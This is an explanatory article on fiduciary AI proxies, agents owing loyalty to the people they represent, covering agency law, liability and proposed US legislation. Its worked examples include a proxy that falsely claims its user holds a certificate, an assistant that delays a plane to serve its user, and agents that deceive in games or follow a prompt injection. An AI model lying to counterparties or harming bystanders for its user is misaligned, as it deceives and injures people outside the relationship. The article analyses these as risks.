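# Fiduciary AI Proxies: AI Agents Bound by a Duty of Loyalty to the People They Represent

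## What a fiduciary AI proxy is and why it is proposed

A fiduciary AI proxy is an AI agent that represents one person in dealings with others, under a legal or contractual duty to put that person's interests first. "AI agent" here means an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and the term implies no legal status. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, has discretion over someone else's interests and must use it for their benefit. Fiduciary AI proxies are still a proposal, and Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to the conversational agents that people already consult about their money and mental health.

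Suppose that Ruth, a freelance translator, wants a year of work from a publisher. The publisher negotiates through an AI agent, so Ruth sends one too. Her agent is the proxy, and Ruth is its principal, the person it acts for. The publisher and its agent are the counterparty. A developer trained the model underlying Ruth's proxy, and a deployer runs the proxy for customers, though one company may do both. The two agents settle the rate, the deadlines and a clause under which Ruth keeps her autumn free for the publisher's biggest book. Ruth sees little of this. She gave the proxy a minimum rate and a few preferences, and it decides the rest, including whether to mention that she has no other work lined up.

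Fiduciary duties govern that discretion. The duty of loyalty requires the proxy's side to act for Ruth's benefit, without undisclosed conflicts of interest or secret profit. If the deployer collects a fee from the publisher for every signed contract, and the proxy accepts a poor rate to earn it, that is a failure of loyalty. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence the task calls for, which would include noticing a clause that lets the publisher cancel without notice.

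A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty or the duty of care even when things go well. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty of loyalty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict of interest has already tainted her judgment. A fiduciary who fails to find out something relevant that she could have found out breaches the duty of care, even if her decision turns out to be right. Lange adds duties of good faith and candour, but acknowledges that some scholars treat loyalty and care as the core.

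Ruth might need a fiduciary proxy for two reasons. The first is that the agent most readily available to her may come from the marketplace where she finds her clients, and may serve the marketplace rather than her. The second is more speculative. AI agents may come to trust one another's promises on grounds that no human can offer, and the publisher may then reserve its best terms for counterparties whose promises it can check.

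### From trustees to agent advocates

The law has dealt for centuries with the problem of letting one person make decisions on another's behalf. A legal agent is a person or firm that has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of the subject, classes the relationship as fiduciary. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) shows why AI agents raise the same problem, using the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it should come back for consent or whether it may hand tasks to other agents. This is an example of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the agent knows more than the principal and may have other interests.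 No list of instructions covers every case, and the duty of loyalty gives the agent a standard to follow in the cases that are left out.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied the idea to internet companies, first in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) and then at length in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). Doctors and lawyers encourage clients to confide in them, even though clients cannot easily monitor what they do. Balkin argued that many online services also invite trust and are hard to monitor, so they should owe their users special duties over the information they gather, though perhaps narrower duties than a doctor's. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin and Zittrain (2016) asked why Google and Facebook may use people's information for their own ends when doctors and lawyers may not. Under their voluntary scheme,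 which Balkin outlined in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), companies that accepted the duties would be protected from a wide range of state and local laws. Khan and Pozen questioned the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*.

Balkin's duties concern what a company does with data. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) focused instead on what an assistant recommends and does, and they already considered assistants that would negotiate the purchase of a home. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and gives priority to the user's interests. They doubt that disclosure alone is enough, because companies bury their notices in terms of use or issue so many that people click them away. They therefore propose that companies charge for use of the assistant,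 through a subscription or the price of a device, and never earn revenue that depends on what it does for the user. They also suggest that AI loyalty could exceed a human professional's, because software presumably has no salary or pride to protect. Even so, the company that runs the software has revenue to protect, and that is the source of the conflict in Ruth's case.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue against leaving such agents to the platforms. They first distinguish intermediaries in three ways. An intermediary may represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between both sides, as a matchmaker does. It may work for the people it connects or extract value for itself. It may simply pass things along or determine what the parties can do. On this account, today's large platforms are self-interested go-betweens that shape the dealings between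 their users. A marketplace can favour its own products in what it shows, and eBay blocks users' attempts to swap contact details and deal elsewhere.

A platform agent, the paper's term for an agent controlled by such a company, would inherit this position and strengthen it. Targeted advertising works on averages and rarely sways a particular person, but an agent that has handled someone's mail and shopping for years has about as much knowledge of that person as a close friend does, and the company could use it to manipulate them. People who delegate their buying stop checking for themselves, so the company can steer them towards its own goods or those of vendors who pay. The agent's accumulated knowledge also makes it hard to leave. An agent that reads the web for its user determines what the user sees and how it is worded. The company could also use the agent's built-in guardrails to block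 conduct it dislikes in advance, whether or not its rules are legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as the default path because the platforms already have the users, the data and billions in sunk investment, and the younger AI companies mostly want to become platforms themselves.

The proposed alternative, the agent advocate, runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It represents the user and has no obligations to the platform. When both sides of a deal have an advocate, the intermediary loses much of its power, because the advocates can talk directly, monitor any matching service that remains, and switch to a better one. Advocates could also combine feeds from several platforms, which makes it easier to leave any one of them, and could organise users who would never find the time to do it themselves.

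Kapoor and colleagues do not expect the market to produce fiduciary AI proxies on its own. They want public support for capable open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and for the computing power to run them. They also want competition rules that stop platforms from shutting agents out. Finally, they call for shared infrastructure: open protocols for communication between agents, credentials that identify an agent and might certify its fiduciary responsibility, and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion.

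Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that platform agents may prove too unreliable to matter, or that people will prefer them for convenience. They reply that even a partial risk is worth preventing, which seems fair. They also consider the objection that advocates do nothing about fraud, collusion between agents or lost jobs. They reply that the proposal targets only platform harms, and that with suitable safeguards advocates are a Pareto improvement on the default, meaning better for some and worse for nobody. The Pareto claim is too strong, because they grant elsewhere that advocates may embolden malicious users, and the victims of those users would be worse off unless the safeguards worked very well.

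The objection about incentives is harder to answer. A company that builds a faithful agent today has the same profit motive as a platform, and it may change course once it has customers. Kapoor and colleagues concede this and point back to their reforms. Open models and easy switching would help, but users can only switch away from a betrayal they have noticed. A fiduciary duty would give users a claim against the company even after it changed course, and this is the main thing the fiduciary proposal adds to the advocate proposal. Meanwhile, *Loyal Agents*, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the Innovation Lab of the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, is prototyping agents that act on a consumer's authority and plans a neutral service to rate them.

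### Promises that a person cannot make

Even if Ruth has a perfectly loyal proxy, she may lose the contract because the publisher doubts that she will keep her autumn free.

A credible commitment is a promise the other side can rely on because breaking it is impossible or visibly not worth it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the usual ways to make breaking a promise unattractive. Cheating damages a person's reputation and loses them future business, and a central authority can enforce contracts. But Ruth's reputation means little to a publisher that has never heard of her, and a lawsuit over one late book may cost more than it recovers. The publisher therefore hedges by splitting the book among several translators at a lower rate, although one committed translator would have suited everybody better. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists the inability to commit among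 the key reasons why rational parties sometimes fail to cooperate.

If a translation company's AI agent were in Ruth's place, the company could show the agent's code to the publisher. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that anyone with an agent's source code can simulate what that agent will do, so the publisher could test whether it would drop the book for a better-paid offer for October. The company could also fix the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, so that it would still follow the same rule in October. Ruth may be entirely sincere in March, but nobody can inspect her intentions or keep them from changing.

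Two sides can also have reason to trust each other if they run copies of the same program, since each can reason that the other will cheat if it cheats and cooperate if it cooperates. AI agents might also make promises about memory. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that look at paid content for a user, decline to buy it and then provably forget it. This would let a publisher show a bidder an unreleased manuscript without risk, whereas a human reader can only promise to keep quiet. Promises that rely on such features, which AI agents may have and humans lack, are called AI-grade commitments.

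So far these are mostly possibilities. Game theorists have proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single encounter. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the early constructions required the two programs to match exactly, and that language-model agents in games with open code have both cooperated and deceived. Language models are also hard to inspect. Kolt describes the decisions of AI agents as uninterpretable, and a simulation covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats the exchange of source code as suited to conventional software and suggests that language-model agents might instead commit to values, but agents could falsely profess those values. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) cautions that many firms would refuse to be simulated.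 Bots are also more prone than people to multiply under false identities.

People can also use some of the same tools. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that it works the same way for two humans as for two agents. Ruth could use one to put down a deposit that she forfeits if she misses the deadline. But she cannot match commitments that lie in the agent's own workings. Those would matter most where no digital record can show whether someone kept a promise, such as a promise to give the book her full attention.

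*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if AI-grade commitments become practical, better cooperation among agents could disadvantage people who are less able to use the technology. In Ruth's case, the publisher would give the autumn book to the company whose agent it had tested. A proxy might let Ruth compete for the book by making a promise on her behalf in a form that the publisher's agent can check. But Ruth can revoke the proxy's authority or switch it off, and either step would end a commitment that exists inside the agent. For now, the platform problem is the better-founded reason to want a fiduciary proxy, because it extends existing business practices, while the commitment problem depends on techniques that language-model agents have not yet mastered.

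### Loyalty, alignment, obedience and competence

Loyalty to a user is easily confused with other qualities that make an AI system good. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act in accord with some set of values, which need not be one user's. Aguirre and colleagues point out that a system might be loyal to a company, a nation or humanity as a whole. They also discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has accidentally booked two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general, who is flying in. His assistant gets the secretary-general's plane delayed, which serves the user but is bad for everyone else on board. Aguirre and colleagues answer that true loyalty would reflect the user's own manners and conscience, with some minimum weight for other people. This works for users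 who have a conscience, but they admit that a loyal assistant also makes users who mean harm more capable of it, so the limits have to come from outside the relationship between user and assistant.

Erickson argues that a fiduciary agent should not always obey its user. It should refuse to give advice on self-harm, as a doctor would, but it should still answer a question about vaping, with a warning about the risks. Erickson gives no rule for when to refuse, only considerations such as how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on others. The lack of a rule matters because an agent that too readily overrides its principal for the principal's own good no longer represents them.

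A proxy that misjudges the going rate and asks too little for Ruth's work has failed in competence but not in loyalty. Erickson compares it to a parent, who owes a child a fiduciary duty and still makes honest mistakes. Greater skill does not make a proxy loyal, either. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* that a more capable model amplifies whatever objective its owner gave it, so a model built to increase retention and revenue gets better at keeping users as it improves. Lange describes how a failure of competence can become a failure of loyalty. A developer that trains its assistant on satisfaction ratings is relying on an imperfect measure of what users need, which is at first a problem of competence. It becomes a problem of loyalty once the developer knows that the measure is misleading and keeps it because correcting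 it would reduce engagement.

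## Whether the software, its developer or its deployer owes the duty

A developer that keeps training its assistant on a measure it knows is misleading is disloyal in the everyday sense, but Ruth could sue for disloyalty only if the developer, or someone else behind her proxy, owed her a legal duty of loyalty. The most natural source of that duty is agency, the relationship between a principal and a legal agent.

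### How an agency relationship forms

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency by three elements: the principal's assent to another person acting for her, her control over that person, and that person's consent. When all three are present, that person owes her a duty of loyalty.

Ruth clearly gave her assent when she opened an app, entered a minimum rate and told the proxy to negotiate. But the definition requires her to give that assent to another person, and the only persons who could receive it are the companies behind the app. Someone who hires a human negotiator knows whom she has appointed, while Ruth may never have heard of the firm that trained the model.

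Control is harder to judge. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the Restatement's commentary, under which a principal must always be able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. Ruth can instruct her proxy and switch it off, but she can assess its work only from its reports and the contract it brings back. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that the real control lies in the model's weights, the deployer's standing instructions, the tools and the safety filters, none of which a user can see or change. This objection proves less than it seems to, because a client can't see or change what goes on in her lawyer's head either, and she is still the lawyer's principal.

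DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which the right of control was missing. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a woman sued a website's operator and its commercial sponsor over a message on the site that accused her of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. The sponsor had given the operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what appeared on the site. Paying someone and expecting to benefit does not create an agency relationship, so Ruth's subscription would not by itself make the deployer her legal agent.

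Partly for this reason, Genasci Smith, Wu and King think the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers (*Designing Loyalty*, policy brief, Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026). That seems right for a developer that takes no instructions from Ruth, but it is less clear for a deployer whose whole service is carrying out her instructions.

The software itself cannot owe the duty as a legal agent because it cannot consent to that role. Desai and Riedl point out that people can build and launch an AI agent without its agreement. The proxy may output a statement that it would be delighted to represent Ruth, but the statement puts the program under no obligation. Agency law otherwise requires little of an agent. DeMott notes that a minor who could not bind himself to a contract may still act as a legal agent and bind an adult principal to the same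 contract. But the minor is a person, which in agency law means anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Corporations qualify, so a corporate deployer could consent even though its software cannot. It arguably does so when it offers to negotiate for its customers, although its terms of service may deny this.

### The program as an instrument

The Restatement expressly provides, in a comment to section 1.04, that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent. The comment, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, compares programs to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the American states, likewise treats an "electronic agent"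 as a machine and a tool.

An employer may escape liability when an employee goes on what lawyers call a frolic, acting for his own purposes outside the job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is unlike this employee, even if neither its designer nor its user foresaw the malfunction. So if the proxy signs something absurd, Ruth can't tell the publisher that it was acting on its own account. Treating the proxy as an instrument protects the publisher, but it gives Ruth no claim against the companies, since an instrument such as a fax machine owes nobody loyalty. The rule is also hard to apply when two parties use the same program, as Ruth does to get a contract and the deployer does to earn a subscription.

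The Restatement's comment describes programs as they are "at present", which Powell reads as leaving room to treat later programs differently. He argues that the drafters had in mind programs that merely follow fixed instructions, whereas newer systems cope with surroundings and events that nobody specified. He thinks the law should recognise such systems as persons because they are autonomous. If it does not, he suggests, someone could set up a limited liability company with no members and let the software run it, though he concedes that legislatures could prevent this. An article in Communications of the ACM gives a more practical reason for treating sophisticated programs as legal agents. Doing so would apply a large body of existing law that protects users and the people they deal with, and it need not involve any concern for the rights of programs.

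Under both proposals, Ruth still needs someone who can pay. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets to pay a judgment. A company run by software could hold money or insurance, but lawmakers could require the deployer to do the same without giving it a separate entity it could use to avoid liability.

### From the software to a company

If the software cannot owe the duty, a company has to, and the dispute is about which company and on what ground.

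Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to place the duty on both developers and deployers. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a US law on workplace benefits, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A deployer would therefore owe Ruth loyalty while its agent negotiated for her, but not when the deployer set her subscription price. They propose starting with healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, so protection might take a long time to reach a freelance translator like Ruth.

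Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can act now, without legislation. He says a fiduciary duty arises from the trust that a system invites. A court would look at how the deployer markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people rely on it. The case for a duty would be strong if an app introduced itself as Ruth's personal negotiator, and weak if she decided to treat a general chatbot as one. The program's own words can give rise to the duty, but the deployer owes it because the deployer put the program in front of a vulnerable user. Marks uses the same test to explain why Balkin's information fiduciaries never took hold in law. Digital platforms had no defined purpose, and their users delegated little to them and didn't depend on them as a client depends on an adviser.

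Marks and the Stanford brief disagree less than they seem to, and could both be right. The brief expresses doubt that *agency* law will reach the companies. Marks relies on courts' wider practice of recognising fiduciary relationships from the facts of a case, which does not require a principal in control. His approach would help Ruth sooner, but a deployer might not learn that it had invited too much trust until it was sued.

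Others use agency law mainly as a guide to what could go wrong. Kolt uses it to diagnose the problems of delegation but doubts that its usual remedies will work on AI agents, which act very fast and on a huge scale. Desai and Riedl treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask engineers to meet it by other means. Software can be given much less room to disobey a duty to report than a human agent has. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for at most $4 a pint can buy only through whatever interface the shop provides for outside programs, and the shop can build checks into it.

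These advantages are real, but they concern limits. A price cap holds whatever the proxy has learned to favour, but the proxy can stay within every limit Ruth set and still steer her towards a publisher that pays the deployer. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that computer science has no account of loyalty or conflicts of interest, and they want developers to make both part of alignment training. Cheong and colleagues see a drawback in this. Loyalty is a standard by which others judge a human agent's conduct, including in situations that nobody foresaw. Engineers who build it into software have to turn it into a design specification, which means someone must anticipate those situations. Ruth then loses much of the benefit of loyalty, which was that it covered whatever her instructions left out. A duty on the company would restore some of that benefit, because a court could still judge the result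 by the open standard.

Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy with human agents more broadly. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but a trainer, a host and an application developer all shape what the proxy does, and each may have its own interests. The law also relies on the agent's self-interest to enforce loyalty. A broker stays loyal because she could lose her income or reputation, and a program has neither. They add that *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs, also fits badly, because courts look for signs such as drunkenness or a personal motive to decide whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job.

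But even on this sceptical view, the company still owes the duty. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that makes much the same argument, describes a hypothetical literary agency called LitAI, whose AI agents pitch new authors' manuscripts. The software cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author. The only plausible arrangement is that LitAI is the author's legal agent and is responsible for everything its software does. By contrast, when someone books a flight through an airline's own AI agent, the agent serves the airline and the customer is the counterparty.

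So the sceptics of fiduciary AI are objecting to the idea that liability will directly improve the software. A lawsuit can frighten LitAI into spending heavily on monitoring, but the company may still not know how to stop its model from defaming rival authors.

### Whether loyalty needs a mind

A more fundamental objection is that software is the wrong kind of thing to be loyal. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

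1. Loyalty governs how a fiduciary deliberates as well as what she does.
2. A loyal fiduciary gives weight to her principal's interests for the right reasons. If she serves them by luck, or for some other reason, she has not been loyal.
3. Software does not act for reasons of this kind.
4. Therefore software cannot be loyal, however well it behaves.

Galoob and Leib (2014), in *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations*, defend the claims about deliberation and reasons, though not the conclusion about software. They contrast fiduciary duties with promises. If Ruth promises a chapter by Friday, forgets, and happens to send it on Thursday, she has still kept her promise. But if a trustee means to buy shares in her brother's company and buys a sound pension fund by clicking on the wrong line, on their view she has not been loyal to her beneficiary, even though the beneficiary does well.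 Fordham Law News' *In Fiduciaries We Trust* similarly distinguishes following a norm from conforming to it, which means doing what the norm requires for other reasons. A proxy that wins Ruth a high rate only because its training rewarded large contracts would at best conform to the duty of loyalty.

The premise about software is the most open to dispute because it depends on what counts as acting for a reason. Even someone who rejects the premise would struggle to show that a particular proxy had the right reasons. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning does not faithfully record how it reached its answer.

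The premises about loyalty are contested too. Galoob and Leib developed their view against two rival views, one that treats fiduciary duties as a kind of contractual duty and one that reduces them to a set of prohibitions. If fiduciary duties are only prohibitions, a proxy that never does anything forbidden has met its duty, whatever its reasons.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the question, as Marks describes their proposal, by treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and holding them to objective standards that substitute for a state of mind. These would include fiduciary standards where an AI system does a fiduciary's work. An objective standard compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person in the same role would have done. The duty of care already works this way, so an agent who honestly tried her best can still breach it. Some loyalty rules also depend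 on conduct. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who breaches the duty of loyalty by trading stocks on information from a client. A court could therefore judge whether Ruth's proxy bargained as a loyal negotiator would have, without deciding what, if anything, it had in mind. Marks objects that this approach assumes fiduciary treatment applies, which his own test is supposed to determine.

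Objective standards do miss something, because a proxy that serves Ruth by coincidence passes the test until her interests and the deployer's diverge, and then it fails her. But if the company owes the duty, a court can examine its employees' reasons. They choose what to reward in training and whether to take a publisher's money, and they leave contracts and e-mails as evidence. So even if Galoob and Leib are right about loyalty, the deployer's staff can meet or fail their standard. Ruth still won't have a person who thinks about her in particular, because the staff are designing for thousands of customers at once.

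### Who answers for a bad contract

Suppose Ruth's proxy signs her up for 300,000 words at 10 cents a word, her stated minimum, when comparable translators get 13 cents. She is $9,000 worse off. The developer trained a model that concedes too easily under pressure. The deployer, which built the app, secretly takes 2% of the contract's value, or $600, from the publisher. The proxy looked up the going rate in a database run by a third company, the tool provider, and the figures were three years old. The proxy also told the publisher, falsely, that Ruth has a certificate in legal translation. The rules above narrow down how an American court would divide responsibility, but the answer is still partly guesswork.

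Ruth can't sue the proxy, and she probably can't escape the contract. The proxy was her instrument, and it did not go below the minimum she set.

Ruth's best claim is against the deployer for disloyalty, if a statute, a contract or Marks's test makes the deployer a fiduciary. Taking the secret $600 would be a breach even if the rate had been excellent. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists the usual remedies, which here would mean handing over the $600, compensating Ruth for whatever the conflict of interest cost her, and perhaps refunding her subscription for the period of disloyalty. Without the secret fee, she could still argue that the deployer breached its duty of care by relying on an old database. That claim is weaker because, as Cheong and colleagues note, no profession has yet established what a careful AI agent does.

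The tool provider neither promised Ruth anything nor undertook to represent her, so she would need an ordinary claim against it, such as negligence. The deployer could sue it under their contract for the data. The developer is almost as remote from Ruth. Even under the Stanford proposal, a developer owes loyalty only when an agent "under its control" acts for the user, and a firm that licenses its model to the deployer may not have that control. A tendency to give way is also a failure of competence rather than loyalty, though the developer would look disloyal if it had trained the model to favour publishers that were its business partners.

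The publisher may also have a claim over the certificate. A human negotiator would be personally liable for the lie, but there isn't one here, so only Ruth and possibly the deployer could be liable. Desai and Riedl recount a dispute in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Air Canada had offered its own chatbot to customers, whereas Ruth only subscribed to hers, so a court might hold the deployer liable instead of her. If it didn't, she would have to recover her loss from the deployer herself.

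All of this depends on finding out why the rate was so low. The secret fee, the old figures and the pliable model would each produce the same contract, and the evidence that could distinguish them is mostly in the deployer's logs. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. The deployer would then have to show that something other than its secret fee cost Ruth the $9,000.

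## Imposing the duty by statute, contract or pledge

Ruth's claim to the secret $600 depends on whether the deployer owed her loyalty, and she might not find out until a court ruled on it. Congress could settle that in advance by statute. Without a statute, the deployer could promise loyalty in its contract with Ruth or pledge it to the public. The choice affects which companies owe the duty, how much it requires, who can enforce it and what a breach costs.

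### The AI AGENT Act

Genasci Smith and colleagues regard the AI AGENT Act as Congress's most direct engagement with AI agents so far. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. He is the only sponsor, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is still pending there, and the firm's account of the introduced version describes the same main parts as the draft.

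The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, centres on the "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A right of delegation would let its users appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as if they did it themselves. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who brings her own agent to the site. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure Alexa served her interests and not the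 company's.

Ruth might not benefit from the bill. If her freelance marketplace has only three million customers, or if her proxy deals directly with the publisher's agent, no large platform is involved and her proxy probably isn't a custodial user agent. The bill targets the power of platforms and barely affects negotiations between individuals and ordinary firms.

Where the bill applies, the agent must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It must keep real-time records that she can ask to see. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only if she specifically agrees and the other agent owes her the same duties. It may use her data only as the service reasonably requires, and never for advertising,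 behavioural profiling or sale.

A summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) calls this a "duty of loyalty", and the office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* refers to "fiduciary-like legal obligations". The draft contains neither "loyalty" nor "fiduciary", and it requires less than the traditional duty because its self-dealing rule covers only conduct that leaves the user worse off. If the deployer had taken its $600 and still got Ruth an excellent rate, she would have to argue that she reasonably expected her agent not to take secret fees. Warner's office even mentions affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as a possible source of revenue for agents that do not put their own interests ahead of the consumer's.

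The bill also forbids benefits to "the custodial user agent", which is software and cannot hold money. A court would presumably read this to include the company, but it would be better to write that into the bill.

Under the bill, no contract, terms of service or user consent can remove or limit the duties. Any term that conflicts with them is also irrelevant to what the user could reasonably expect, so the deployer couldn't lower Ruth's expectations with a sentence about commissions deep in its terms of service.

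The draft makes an agent's provider, meaning whoever operates or offers it, responsible for the agent. This includes the deployer but not a developer that merely licenses its model to the deployer. It also includes a user who runs an agent for herself, so someone with an agent advocate on her own laptop would apparently have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface. The duties formally fall on the software, but the provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as its own. The draft is less clear about a single betrayal. If the deployer had sensible measures in place and Ruth was the only customer its agent betrayed, it might not be penalized.

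Registration may begin with the provider's own statement that it complies, which the FTC or an approved certification body must evaluate within 180 days. Certification creates a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would have to assume the provider had kept its duties until someone showed otherwise. Cheong and colleagues suggested roughly the opposite for cases where the defendant holds the evidence. Access to the agent's records would help Ruth rebut the presumption, but a record of what her proxy did may not show why it preferred one publisher to another.

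The presumption is therefore only as reliable as the certifiers' tests. Goodman warns that it is technically very hard to keep agents faithful and to verify that they have stayed faithful, and that even willing providers may not be able to control their agents entirely. The certifiers also need to be independent. The draft excludes any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but a certifier could still get all its revenue from the industry as a whole.

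The FTC could enforce the duty by removing a provider from the register, which would cut the provider's agents off from the platforms' interfaces, or by seeking fines that count each affected user as a separate violation. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. It leaves state law in place except where the two are inconsistent, so Ruth could still bring any claim she had for breach of contract or fiduciary duty.

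The bill does not resolve much of what went wrong with Ruth's contract. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something unauthorised. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive room than she had in mind. An agent may also follow a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a web page that the model treats as its user's. The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies on fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents, but the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, not to users.

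Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which Senator Josh Hawley promoted planned legislation to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. This could help people attacked by someone else's agent, whereas a duty of loyalty addresses betrayal by one's own.

### Four obligations from Stanford

The duty that the Stanford brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues would place on developers and deployers has at least four parts:

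1. Companies disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. They don't let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. They obtain her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

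The disclosure rule would apply to the $600 no matter how good Ruth's rate was, and the AI AGENT Act has no express equivalent. But the brief is more lenient on data. It would allow a company to use Ruth's data for advertising or model training with her informed consent, while the Act would prohibit using it for advertising even if she consented. The Act seems right on this point. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves argue that disclosure works only for people who have an alternative and the time, attention and skill to evaluate what is disclosed, and the same is true of consent.

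The rule on high-stakes actions would suit Ruth's promise to keep her autumn free, which could cost her more than a poor rate. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not want a human to approve every step, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Someone would therefore have to decide which decisions are important enough to need approval, and a month without other work, which is trivial for a large agency, is serious for a freelancer.

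Genasci Smith and colleagues also found a gap in Warner's draft. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop ways of verifying an agent's identity and authority, but it doesn't require providers to adopt them. At present an agent typically logs in with its user's credentials and appears to be the user. The other side can't tell whether a request goes beyond what the user authorised, and a court may later have no record of which company was responsible. They would make compliance with the new standard a condition of registration.

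The European Law Institute has drafted rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The Institute is an independent association of lawyers and scholars, so its rules bind nobody unless a legislature adopts them.

### Putting loyalty in the contract

Without waiting for a legislature, the deployer could promise in its terms to act only in Ruth's interest, to take no money from publishers and to give her records that let her check whether it has kept these promises. The lawyer Dazza Greenwood has proposed a similar contractual approach called "Observable Contractual Loyalty".

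A contract can require more than the AI AGENT Act does. It could ban every commission, harmful or not, and cover direct negotiations with a publisher of any size. But it binds only the company that signs it. The developer and the provider of the out-of-date database would owe Ruth nothing under the deployer's terms unless the deployer had obtained matching promises from them.

Ruth would enforce the promise herself, in court or, if the terms require it, in private arbitration. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the loss the breach caused, but a secret fee may cause no loss. If the proxy accepted 10 cents a word because its figures were three years old, rather than because of the fee, Ruth might recover almost nothing. A well-drafted contract would state in advance what the company pays for a breach, perhaps any undisclosed fee in full plus a year's subscription.

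The bigger weakness is that the deployer writes the terms. It can leave out the duty of loyalty, promise it only "where commercially reasonable" or remove it in the next update, and Ruth has no bargaining power to object. The non-waiver clause in Warner's bill is meant to solve this problem. A translators' association negotiating for thousands of members might get much better terms than Ruth could alone.

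Even so, an express promise has some value beyond the contract. Marks's test is based on the trust that a company invites, so a deployer that has promised in writing to put Ruth first would find it hard to deny that it was her fiduciary. She could then seek fiduciary remedies as well as those for breach of contract.

### What makes a pledge binding

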